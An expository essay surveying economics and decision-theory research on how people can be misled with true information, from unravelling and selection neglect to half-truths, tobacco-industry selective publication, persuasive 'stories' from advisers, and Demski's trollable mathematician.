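### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that selective silence shouldn't work. Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. He knows the quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing, but he can't lie. The buyer will pay a price equal to the quality she expects.

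If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would lose money by staying silent, so they show their proof. She then knows that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 show their proof as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also do better by showing theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and she takes silence to mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling. It leaves the buyer fully informed, even though nobody forces the sellers to disclose anything and every seller wants her to think as well of him as possible.

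The argument assumes, among other things, that proof is free. If proof costs 0.6, a seller with a 2 gets 1.4 by proving it, less than the 1.5 he gets by staying silent among the 1s and 2s. The unravelling then stops at 3.

Another assumption is that the buyer can be sure the seller knows the quality. Suppose half of all sellers have never tested their product and so have nothing to show. A silent seller might then have nothing to hide. If the tested sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the average quality of all silent sellers is about 2.6. These tested sellers gain by keeping quiet, because they get paid as though they had 2.6. In the same way, a job candidate who lists no exam grade could be hiding a bad one or could never have taken the exam.

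The most important condition here is that buyers draw the inference. Suppose that some of them infer nothing from silence and expect the average, 3. If they make up more than half of the market, a seller with a 2 gets more than 2 on average by staying silent, even if every other buyer assumes the worst. Naive buyers therefore lose money and also give sellers a reason to withhold information from everyone else.

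### What people do with silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game much like this one. A sender received a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or leave his message blank, but he couldn't send a false number. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer her guess was, while the sender earned more the higher she guessed.

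Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, whereas full unravelling would have left almost nothing hidden. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about a blank message. When the experimenters asked players what they expected each other to do, senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who withheld more expected receivers to be more generous. Hiding a low number was therefore a reasonable response to the receivers they faced.

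Receivers in this game might have failed because they misjudged the senders, who were other people with motives of their own. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed that possibility by having a computer choose what to show, using a rule that participants knew. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her the remaining numbers that agreed with her guess and left out the others, but it always showed at least three. Participants had to answer questions about how this worked before they could start.

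In one task, the first number was 150. A participant who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The two missing numbers must each have been 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate counts each as 70, which lowers the average to 110. The 74 participants in this condition gave a median answer of 120, halfway between the naive answer and the correct one.

A comparison group of 38 people received the same information, except that the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Their median answer was 110, so they could do the arithmetic when they saw all the numbers.

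The halfway result is somewhat misleading, because few people consistently answered halfway. Enke put each answer on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (ignoring the missing numbers completely) and looked for each person's most common result. About 60% of people were best described by a score of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Roughly half of participants followed a stable method, and 87% of those were at 0 or 1. A seller facing such an audience has some buyers who account for what he leaves out and others who don't notice that anything is missing.

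Enke ran further versions to find out why. In one, the computer left out numbers at random, so participants had no bias to correct and only had to count each missing number as 100, the overall average. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. When Enke asked participants directly what numbers above or below 100 would average, almost 80% got it right. These results suggest that many participants knew how to account for the missing numbers but never thought about them.

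Participants also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were awkward to add up. Some saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Every missing number was a 70 in both groups, so correcting for it was equally easy, but the people with the awkward numbers took longer. A seller who omits facts can therefore mislead buyers more by making the facts he does mention laborious to add up.

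People also make this error when no computer or sender chooses what to show them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the results of others. The neglect was worse when the others were more sophisticated. One explanation is that skilled investors turn down bad projects, so onlookers see only the projects they accept, which make investing look safer than it is.

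### Hints and feedback

A hint helped a good deal in Enke's experiment. He gave 72 people the same task with an extra line on the screen telling them to also pay attention to the balls the computer had not shown them. Their median neglect was 0.1, compared with 0.5 in a group without the hint. The mean fell less, from 0.5 to 0.3, because some people still neglected the unseen balls despite the hint.

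Feedback gave mixed results. Enke gave 75 people six practice tasks, and after each pair he told them the true averages and what they would have earned. They did no better on the main tasks than people who had no practice. In an earlier version of the experiment, he showed participants the estimates of two other people who had seen the same selected numbers, and most kept their own answer. But Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted blank messages too much specifically when they had no repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback can reduce this mistake in their game.

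The difference may come from what the feedback shows. A receiver who repeatedly learns that a blank message hid a 1 or a 2 finds out directly what a blank message means. Enke's participants could see how far their estimate had been from the true average, but not why, and they had only three rounds of practice. Most buyers are in a worse position than either group, because someone who buys a disappointing car seldom learns which facts the seller left out.

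### Hiding a few facts among many

The numbers missing from Enke's tasks were a large part of the evidence. A sender can do more damage by omitting much less if the receiver's conclusion depends on a few critical facts. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies how harmful such omissions can be.

The model has a set of yes-or-no facts about the present, each with a known probability, and a set of future events that depend on them. An adversary sees all the facts and can hide a limited number of them. The observer sees the rest and predicts the future events using Bayes' rule, giving each hidden fact its known probability. She calculates correctly but doesn't consider that someone chose which facts to hide.

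Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, and fails if any part is faulty. One part is faulty. The seller truthfully reports that the other 99 are sound and doesn't mention the faulty one. The buyer gives the unmentioned part its usual 1% chance of a fault, so she is 99% sure that the machine will work, even though it is certain to fail.

This trick depends on there being only one or two faults, but with a bigger machine the seller can do it almost every time. A machine with 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, will have about ten faulty parts and is almost certain to have at least one. If he leaves out exactly ten parts, all of them faulty, she is still 99% sure that the machine will work. Estornell and colleagues prove more generally that in some networks of facts, as the number of facts grows, hiding some of them pushes the observer's beliefs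 as far from the truth as possible, so hiding facts is as effective as lying.

The buyer in the first example should reach a very different conclusion if she is suspicious of the seller. If she knows that he always leaves out one part, and that he leaves out the faulty one when there is exactly one, she should think the machine has about a 50% chance of failing. This is because machines with no faults and machines with one are almost equally common, and he would have given her the same report about either. If she knows that he leaves out a part only when it is faulty, she should be certain that the machine will fail.

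Finding the best facts to hide can be extremely hard, however. Estornell and colleagues show that it can require solving satisfiability, a famous computer science problem of finding a combination of yes and no values that makes a complicated logical formula true. Suppose a future event will happen exactly when the present facts satisfy the formula. Every fact is actually "yes", but each was very unlikely beforehand, so the observer assumes "no" for any fact the adversary hides. He can therefore set each fact to "yes" or "no" in her mind by choosing what to hide. To make her expect the event, he has to find a combination that satisfies the formula.

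Computer scientists know no efficient method for finding the adversary's best possible distortion, and most believe that none exists. If they are right, no efficient method can guarantee the adversary even a hundredth of that distortion, or any share that shrinks only polynomially as the number of facts grows.

The problem gets easier when the facts combine in simpler ways. Suppose each voter's opinion next month depends only on how many of her friends like a candidate today. The adversary still can't efficiently get arbitrarily close to the best choice, but if more support among her friends always moves her the same way, he can guarantee himself 1/n of the distortion that the best choice would achieve, where n is the number of facts. Estornell and colleagues combined the method that gives this guarantee with a rule of thumb, to keep hiding whichever fact adds most to the distortion, and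 the combination worked well on randomly generated networks. If each fact adds a fixed amount to the probability of an event, the adversary can find the best choice quickly by ranking the facts by their effect and hiding those at the top.

The hardness result gives a buyer little protection. It shows that finding the best possible omission is hard in the worst case, but a seller only needs an omission that is good enough. The man with the faulty machine can find one without any difficult computation.

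### The tobacco industry's real studies

Sellers can also mislead people who have plenty of honest sources. In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies set up a committee to fund research. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the industry used science to delay regulation. The industry publicised independent research that suited it, paid for its own research, and published those results selectively. It could do this without faking data, because a true effect doesn't show up in every study.

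James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner model this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). Scientists compare a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better, but which they think could be slightly better or slightly worse. In the case of tobacco, the new option might be treating smoking as dangerous. In each round, scientists who favour the new option test it repeatedly, share their results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests. They receive studies from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, and update on each study as though nobody had selected it.

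The propagandist can pass on only those of the scientists' studies in which the new option happened to do badly, or he can run his own studies and publish only the ones with that result. In the simulations, either tactic can make policymakers confident of the wrong answer while the scientists reach the right one.

The coin from earlier shows how this is possible. Suppose it actually lands heads 60% of the time, and each study is ten tosses. A policymaker who takes studies at face value in effect counts heads and subtracts tails. An average study gives her six heads and four tails, a net of two heads. About 17% of studies contain more tails than heads, and the industry passes on only these. This gives the industry an average of about 0.47 net tails for every study a laboratory runs, including those the industry withholds.

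One laboratory that she hears from directly therefore outweighs four that she hears about only through the industry, but not five. If there are ten such laboratories, her credence in the truth will approach zero in the long run, even though every study she sees is genuine. Extra research can even make her beliefs less accurate if she hears about it only from the industry, because it produces more misleading studies.

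Larger studies make the tactic much weaker. With 50 tosses per study, only about 6% of studies contain more tails than heads, and one laboratory she hears from directly can outweigh 42 others.

When the industry runs its own studies, it can choose their size. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner find that a propagandist with a fixed budget does best by running many small studies. The coin gives an idea of how much he gains:

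| How the industry divides 50 tosses | Net tails it can publish, on average |
|---|---|
| One study of 50 tosses | 0.24 |
| Five studies of 10 tosses | 2.4 |
| Fifty studies of 1 toss | 20 |

An independent laboratory that makes 50 tosses and publishes them all contributes ten net heads, which easily outweighs the industry's evidence in the first two rows. In the last row, the policymaker needs more than two such laboratories, or over 100 independent tosses against the industry's 50. The last row is an extreme case, since nobody would publish a single-patient study as proof, but the effect is in the same direction for studies of realistic size.

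She also needs more independent evidence when the effect is smaller. If the coin landed heads only 51% of the time, she would need about 25 independent tosses for every toss the industry made and filtered in this way. Small risks are therefore the easiest to hide, even when they affect enough people to matter a great deal.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner show that journalists who try to be fair by giving both sides can unintentionally influence public belief much as the industry does. With ten-toss studies, a reporter who always pairs one study that favours heads with one that favours tails gives readers about one net head per pair, compared with four from two studies picked at random.

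The policymakers in this model make the same mistake as the naive listener who heard about four tails. A policymaker who knew how many studies were run could also learn from the ones the industry left out. Suppose that 20 laboratories each run one ten-toss study, and the industry sends her every study with more tails than heads. If the coin favoured tails, she would expect to receive about 13, so receiving only three is strong evidence that it favours heads.

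She can make this inference only if someone outside the industry keeps count of the studies. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them publicly before enrolling patients, partly so that readers can tell when results are missing. A register wouldn't have helped against another of the industry's methods, paying for research into other possible causes of smokers' diseases. The companies could have published all the results and still drawn attention away from cigarettes.

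## An adviser who supplies the interpretation

A buyer who has all the facts still has to work out what they mean, and an adviser with a stake in her decision can offer to do that for her. Suppose an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. She knows the first two failed and the next three succeeded. She assumes every company had the same chance of success, and before she saw the record she thought every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. On these assumptions, the sixth company has a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. An adviser who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur learned so much from the two failures that only the last three companies count. If she believes him, her estimate rises to 4/5 (80%).

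In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) use this example to study advisers who cannot add, hide or change any data. The adviser proposes a model, which here means a statement of how probable the known data would be under each hypothesis. The investor compares it with her default model, the one she would use without him, and adopts his if it makes the data at least as probable as hers does. She then applies Bayes' rule correctly. Under her default, the exact sequence of two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 1/60. Under his model, the probability was 1/12, which is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes after the fresh start. She therefore adopts his model, even if the chance of success never changed and her default was right.

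The investor in this theory can judge a story but can't think of one herself. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare her to a comedian's audience, who know whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it.

### The limit on a story

The adviser can't make her believe anything he likes. Let H be the claim he wants her to believe, D the data, and P(H) her prior, which he can't change except by interpreting the data. If she adopts his story, her posterior is

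P(H | D) = P(D | H, story) × P(H) / P(D | story)

No story can make P(D | H, story) greater than 1, and she adopts the story only if P(D | story) is at least P(D | default). Therefore

P(H | D) ≤ P(H) / P(D | default)

Suppose a fund manager has beaten the market three years in a row, and an investor's prior that he is skilled is 0.1. Her default model is that three years are too few to reveal skill, so each result was a coin toss for skilled and unskilled managers alike. Under that model, the data had a probability of 1/8, and no story can raise her credence above 0.1 / (1/8), or 0.8. The adviser reaches this limit by saying that skilled managers always win all three years and unskilled ones do so 1 time in 36. His story gives the data a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/36 = 0.125, which just matches her default.

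If he exaggerates further and tells her that unskilled managers never win three times in a row, she will reject his story, because it gives the data a probability of only 0.1 and she would find coin tosses a better explanation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this a tradeoff between fit and movement. A story that multiplies a credence by eight can't give the data a probability above 1/8. For the same reason, nobody can use one successful free throw to persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James, since successful free throws are common and such players are extremely rare.

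The limit of 0.8 applies to someone who will accept any likelihoods, but most people know enough to rule some out. If the investor is sure that an unskilled manager has a 1/8 chance of three wins, the adviser can only exaggerate how likely a skilled manager is to get them. Even if he convinces her that a skilled manager is certain to get three wins, her belief that this manager is skilled rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or 0.47.

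### Why more data can help the adviser

If the investor gets a fourth year of results, any particular sequence of wins and losses has a probability of 1/16 under her coin-toss model. The formula then gives 1.6, which no longer limits the adviser because credence can't exceed 1. If she were open to any story, he could make her certain that the manager is skilled, whatever the four results were. Similarly, an adviser could raise a completely open-minded listener's estimate for the sixth company to 99%. The record had a probability of 1/60, so he can multiply any part of the listener's prior by up to 60 and concentrate all her belief on the top sixtieth of possible success rates.

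Long, irregular records help the adviser because his listener finds them hard to explain in detail. Surprising events help him for the same reason. He could not persuade American drivers that a red light means go, because they already have an excellent explanation of what they see at red lights.

Extra data can help or hinder the adviser, depending on whether they are open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough ambiguous data, an adviser can induce any belief that the clear data don't rule out. They also prove that enough clear data will prevent him from inducing any particular false belief. For example, supporters and opponents can interpret a presidential candidate's long career in different ways, but no interpretation of a 29-year-old's age would make her eligible.

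### Fitting the story to the record

The adviser sees the record before he chooses his story. With five companies, there are four points at which he could claim that the entrepreneur's chances changed. Even if they never changed and the investor's other assumptions are right, at least one of the four false stories fits the record better than the truth in 57% of cases. In 30% of cases, one both fits better and raises her estimate. Statisticians call this overfitting. The story matches accidents in the past data, so it predicts the future badly.

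To correct for this, the investor would have to list the possible stories and give each one a prior. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing changed and divides the other 10% equally among the four points at which a change could have happened. The record then raises her credence in the adviser's story from 2.5% to 11%, and her estimate for the sixth company, averaged over all five stories, is 61% instead of 80%.

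She can do this for five companies, but real advisers have many more stories to choose from. In the late 1990s, stock analysts who couldn't justify the share prices of internet companies by their profits began to judge the companies by page views. An investor would need to know every measure the analysts might have picked, and how plausible each one was beforehand, to correct for that choice. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that even statisticians are still working out how to correct for this kind of search.

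New data can expose an overfitted story if nobody revises the story to fit them. For *Good to Great* (2001), the business writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what made them different. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that his 30 years of data are eight times as probable under a model in which the companies really changed at the start of those 15 years as under one in which they were just lucky. In the nearly 20 years after he published, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the data are 25% less probable under the model of real change than under the model of luck. Collins replied that eating well is still good advice even if some people later stop. This may be true, but Gershman (2019) notes that philosophers have long worried about claims designed to accommodate awkward evidence,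 because such claims could rescue any theory.

An adviser who also designs the test can plan how to explain away a bad result. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (Ichihashi and Meng, 2021) gives an example that could describe a medical trial. A treatment is equally likely to work or not, and the researcher runs a trial that always gets the right answer. If the result is positive, he reports it honestly and his reader's credence that the treatment works rises to 1. If it is negative, he says that this trial would have come out negative in any case. The reader accepts his story because it makes the negative result certain, whereas an accurate trial had only a 50% chance of producing it, and her credence stays at 0.5. Her credence therefore averages 0.75. If she followed Bayes' rule, it would average 0.5, the same as her prior, by conservation of expected evidence.

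The prosecutor in the earlier courtroom example would gain nothing by supplying the interpretation. Ichihashi and Meng assume that nobody will accept a result that points to innocence as a sign of guilt, so at best he can persuade the judge to disregard it. That returns her to her prior of 0.3, which is too low to convict. Ichihashi and Meng also find that a receiver can benefit from being open to the sender's interpretations. A sender who can explain away bad results has less reason to fear them and so runs more informative tests, and the extra information sometimes outweighs the harm.

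### Hypotheses the listener had never considered

Suppose the adviser instead tells the investor that a business partner was stealing from the first two companies, and that the entrepreneur never fails when nobody is stealing. She had never thought of this. Bayes' rule revises existing credences, and hers already add up to 1 over the hypotheses she had considered. Her credence in the theft hypothesis is therefore 0, and evidence can't raise a credence of 0. She could have reserved some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but she couldn't have said how probable the entrepreneur's record would be in that case, so she would have had no likelihood to put into the rule. One suggestion is to shrink her old credences in proportion to make room for the new hypothesis, but this doesn't settle how much credence the new hypothesis should get.

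Her conclusion depends heavily on the prior probability she gives the thief. Under the explanations she had already considered, the record had a probability of about 1/53. If a thief was certain to produce exactly this record, a prior of 2% gives her a posterior of 52%, while a prior of 0.2% gives her 10%. She has to choose the prior after hearing how well the story fits.

The adviser also chose to mention only the thief, selecting among hypotheses as a seller selects among facts. A rich uncle could also explain the record, if he bought most of what the last three companies sold and has since died. If she gives this story a prior of 2% as well, and it too would have made the record certain, her credence in each story is 34%.

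Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, studies persuaders who want to change a listener's worldview, which may mean showing her evidence that her current view is wrong. Galperti argues that the standard Bayesian framework can't capture this. Galperti also works out when a persuader does best to change her worldview, and when he instead hides the disconfirming evidence and exploits the view she already holds.

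Schwartzstein and Sunderam avoid the problem by giving their receiver no prior over stories. In effect, she treats every story she has heard as equally likely beforehand and every other story as impossible. People may reason this way, but it is hard to defend, because it lets the adviser decide which possibilities she considers.

### Investors and advisers in the laboratory

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory by recruiting people online to play advisers and investors. Each pair saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, after year 2 and before year 9, and that its chance of success had been constant under each chief executive. The investor estimated the company's current chance of success, and the more accurate she was, the more likely she was to earn a bonus.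 The adviser sent her a story made of three numbers: the year of the change, the success rate under the old chief executive and the success rate under the new one. Some advisers did better if her estimate was accurate, some if it was high, and some if it was low. The investor knew that the three types were equally common but not which type her adviser was.

In one version, with 360 participants, advisers knew the true numbers. In another, with 360 different participants, advisers saw only the ten-year record, and investors knew this, so an adviser could offer only an interpretation. In both versions, investors' estimates moved in the direction the adviser wanted. Advisers who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the new chief's success rate and understated the old one's, which kept their stories close to the record.

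The second group then played five more rounds, in which investors chose between a human adviser's story and a computer's. In the first of these rounds, the computer always sent the true numbers, but investors preferred the human's story 49% of the time, so they did hardly better than chance at recognising the truth. Not all of these choices were harmful, because a third of the human advisers had an incentive to help.

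In the other four rounds, Barron and Fries held the computer's figure for the current chance constant and varied only the explanation attached to it. When the explanation fitted the record well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story. This supports the idea that people judge stories by how well they fit the record, although they do so less consistently than the theory assumes.

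Giving an explanation didn't make advisers more persuasive on average. Barron and Fries showed some investors the adviser's full explanation and others only his figure for the current chance, and the two groups' estimates ended up equally close to that figure. But investors who saw a badly fitting explanation trusted the figure less than those who saw none. Asking an adviser for his reasons can therefore be useful, because a bad explanation can reveal that he is being misleading.

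These stories are just three numbers, and ordinary stories may persuade in other ways too. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that, among more than 960,000 comments in online arguments, those that told a story had about 86% higher odds of changing the other person's mind. The analysis accounted for comment length and differences between authors, but it can't show that the storytelling caused the change.

### Competing stories

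In theory, a rival adviser may only cancel out the first one. Suppose one adviser wants the investor to be optimistic about the sixth company, another wants her to be pessimistic, and she is open to any story. Whichever adviser is losing can always tell her that this record was bound to happen, however good or bad the entrepreneur is. No story can fit the record better, and if she accepts it, she learns nothing from the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the only stable outcome is that she keeps her prior estimate of 50%, although the record justifies 57%. Likewise, two opposing lawyers would leave an equally open-minded juror with the verdict she would have reached without the ambiguous evidence. This is less encouraging than Yudkowsky's view that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer.

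An honest expert is also at a disadvantage if she describes the world accurately, because a true account usually has to attribute some of the record to chance. If she presents the true model, the optimistic adviser can raise a completely open-minded investor's belief to 99%. If she instead tells an untrue story that leads to the correct belief of 57% and fits the record as closely as possible, the adviser can raise it only to 76%.

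People may also choose stories for reasons other than how well they fit the evidence. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews a theory by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler in which people adopt whichever causal story makes their prospects look better. If nearly everyone wears a mask and infections are low, the story that masks do nothing is attractive because it implies that people can stop wearing them and still face a low risk. Once people stop wearing masks and infections rise, the story that masks work becomes attractive again because it implies that people can lower their risk by wearing them. In this theory, neither story can permanently replace the other, even though one is true.

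Barron and Fries's results are somewhat more encouraging. When the computer's story fitted the record better, human advisers sent stories that also fitted it better and made less ambitious claims. A good rival story therefore restrained the advisers, even though investors often failed to choose it.

An adviser also has less freedom if he must tell everyone the same story. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two people to invest in a fund that did well last year, and each will invest if he thinks the fund is at least 50% likely to be good. Oscar starts at 40% and Pat at 20%. The broker could persuade either of them in private. But Oscar already finds last year's result unsurprising, so he will only accept a story in which at least 40% of bad funds do well too. Pat accepts the same story but reaches only 38%, so he doesn't invest.

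### Warnings and commitments

Barron and Fries also tried three ways to protect investors, each with 90 investors and 90 advisers. When an adviser's interests conflicted with the investor's, her estimate was normally off by 15.3 percentage points on average. None of the three changes made a statistically significant difference:

| Change | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|
| Investors learn what their adviser wants | −0.7 points |
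| Investors write down their own interpretation before they hear the adviser's | +0.5 points |
| Advisers cannot see the ten-year record | −0.1 points |

The warning about incentives made investors distrust honest and dishonest advice alike. About 30% of the stories from advisers with conflicting interests were true. The warning reduced the average error by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied and increased it by about 2.4 points when he told the truth, though the increase could have been due to chance.

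The theory predicts a similar problem. Suppose the investor in the fund accepts a suspect story only if it makes the data at least twice as probable as her default does. The most any story can achieve falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but she will also reject some true stories. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes an even stricter receiver, who accepts that one thing causes another only if every causal model consistent with the data she sees implies it. This protects her from adopting a story just because she can't think of a rival, provided she can check all the models. But she stays undecided whenever another explanation also fits the data.

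Scepticism can also build up over time. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), receivers compare two models by how well they fit, and in one of them the sender's signals carry no information. To keep receivers listening, the sender has to design his signals so that receivers don't switch to that model.

The second row of the table tests commitment by the listener, and it suggests that forming an opinion before hearing the adviser is not enough protection. The third row comes closer to testing commitment by the adviser, but these advisers still knew the true success rates and could roughly guess the record. A stricter rule would make an adviser state his model before anyone sees the data and then hold him to it.

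An adviser may keep some freedom even when he has to supply his models before the data arrive. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina derives limits on what he can achieve under this condition. Her example is a politician who wants voters to accept him as the legitimate president whatever the reported result. If he may offer more than one model, he can tell voters both that the election is fair and that his opponents might rig it, and leave them to pick whichever story fits the result. A rule that an adviser must never contradict himself also fails to constrain him if he plans ahead. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's version, he tells the listener at each stage that nobody can learn anything from the data so far, and offers the story he wants her to believe only when she has to decide.

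In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people true details that were equally likely under either of two possibilities, so Bayes' rule required no change in belief. But participants often shifted towards treating the two possibilities as equally likely, especially when the details appeared as clues in a story. A communicator could use such details to keep people undecided without lying. This mistake seems easy to prevent, because it almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the clues in the story with explicit messages that there was no information.

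## A mathematician shown true theorems in a chosen order

Unlike the investor who had never thought of a thieving partner, a mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic isn't missing a hypothesis, because every theorem follows from what she already believes. But she has worked out only a few theorems, and someone who knows more can choose which ones to show her and when. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski proves that such a person can push her credence in an unsettled claim as high or as low as he likes, using only true statements. Demski calls this person a troll, and calls a reasoner trollable if she can be manipulated this way.

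### Uncertainty about logical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a mathematician can be unsure what a computer will output. She may not know the input, for instance because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know exactly what the computer is doing but not have had time to work out the result, for instance whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, which is called logical uncertainty.

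Standard probability theory doesn't allow the mathematician to be uncertain about a digit she hasn't computed. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. She would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

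She can't escape by becoming certain of every theorem, at least if her credences come from some computation. Call a sentence provable if it follows from the axioms, refutable if its negation does, and undecidable if neither does. No computer program can separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones. Suppose a program S always stops, and outputs "yes" for every provable sentence, "no" for every refutable one, and either answer for the undecidable ones. A programmer could then write a program D that runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0". If S outputs "yes", D outputs 1, and running D refutes the sentence. If S outputs "no", D outputs 0, and running D proves the sentence. S is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

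This limits what a computable reasoner can believe. If she gave every provable sentence more than 50% and every refutable sentence less, a program could separate them by comparing her credences with 50%. So there is always some theorem to which she gives a credence of at most 50%. The same is true of her credences conditional on some further claim x.

### Halving the odds

Demski's essay contains several versions of the trick. The simplest, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the mathematician's credences are computable, that they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that she gives no theorem a credence of zero. She updates by Bayes' rule on whatever the troll proves.

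Let x be a claim that she neither fully believes nor fully rejects. The troll goes through the theorems of arithmetic until he finds one, t, to which she gives a credence of at most 50% conditional on x. There must be one, for the reason just given. He then proves to her that x implies t. The implication holds whether or not x is true, because t is a theorem.

Suppose her credence in x is 0.8, and she thinks t is as likely as not whether x is true or false:

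| | t is true | t is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x is false | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"x implies t" rules out one combination, in which x is true and t is false. She is left with 0.4 for x and 0.2 against it, so her credence in x falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. In general,

new odds of x = P(t | x) × old odds of x

and since P(t | x) is at most 1/2, the odds at least halve. After the update, her credences are still computable and still obey the same laws, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again. If each announcement exactly halves the odds, her credence goes from 0.8 to 0.67, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2. After ten announcements it is about 0.4%.

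To raise her probability for x again, he uses theorems that she finds doubtful on the assumption that x is false, and proves that not-x implies each of them. Each proof at least doubles the odds of x, so four proofs can raise her probability from 0.2 back to 0.8. He can repeat this as often as he likes, until someone proves or refutes x.

Demski gives a real example of a similar effect. The axiom of choice is a principle of set theory that many mathematicians find obvious. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

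The mathematician doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence. Before the first announcement, she gave a 60% chance to "x implies t" being true, and learning that it was true would lower her credence in x to 0.67. She gave a 40% chance to its being false, and learning that would have made her certain of x. The weighted average is 0.8, her prior. But "x implies t" could not have been false, because t is a theorem, and the troll knew this. She has to give some probability to things that logic rules out, and he can take advantage of that.

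The troll also tells her only the weaker statement, not t itself. If he had told her t, she would have ruled out both combinations in which t is false, and her credence in x would have stayed at 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. She doesn't notice that the weaker statement is true whether or not x is.

### How easy it is to be a troll

Demski had hoped that a mathematician could protect herself by updating on the fact that t is provable instead of on t. He shows that she is still trollable, although the set of sentences the troll can manipulate is somewhat different. For some undecidable sentences, the troll can keep her credence moving forever, bringing it as close as he likes to 0 and to 1 in turn. If a sentence is provable or refutable, her credence will be correct once she sees the proof or refutation, but until then the troll can make it as wrong as he wants.

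A troll also doesn't need to search for suitable theorems. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), Demski shows that the troll can go through all the theorems of arithmetic and announce, for each one, that an undecidable claim x implies it. Many of these announcements will barely affect the mathematician's beliefs. But a computable reasoner of this kind can't give positive probability to x and all the theorems being true together, however likely she thinks each theorem is. Each announcement removes the part of her credence in x that went with the theorem being false. Eventually the announcements remove nearly all of her credence in x and none of her credence in not-x, so her credence in x approaches zero.

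Knowing what he is doing doesn't help her. She may have far more computing power than he does and have worked out that he is going through the theorems in a simple order, but Demski proves that she still can't become certain of his announcements fast enough to keep them from moving her much. She can defend herself by proving the theorems before he gets to them, because she then has nothing left to update on. But if she chooses what to prove by guessing what he will announce next, he still controls the order.

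Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats persuasion through information as a computational problem and argues that a persuasive message can be very hard to find, even though the receiver can easily adopt it once she hears it. The troll's task is easier because he can use thousands of weak messages instead of finding a single decisive one.

### Eisenstat's untrollable mathematician

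A colleague suggested to Demski that the mathematician was making the same mistake as a buyer who takes a seller's facts at face value, and that she should account for how the troll picks his theorems. Demski liked the idea but didn't have a good way to model it.

Sam Eisenstat later found one, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The mathematician imagines a speaker who picks sentences one at a time by a lottery, in which each sentence has a fixed, nonzero chance. He skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in x is the probability that he will ever announce x. When she hears a theorem, she updates on his announcing it at that point in the sequence, and then imagines the lottery continuing from there.

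This sets a lower and an upper bound on her credence in every open sentence. The speaker might pick x next, so her credence in x can't fall below the chance of x in the lottery. He might also pick not-x, so her credence in x can't rise above 1 minus the chance of not-x. No sequence of announcements can move her credence outside these bounds unless the sequence settles x.

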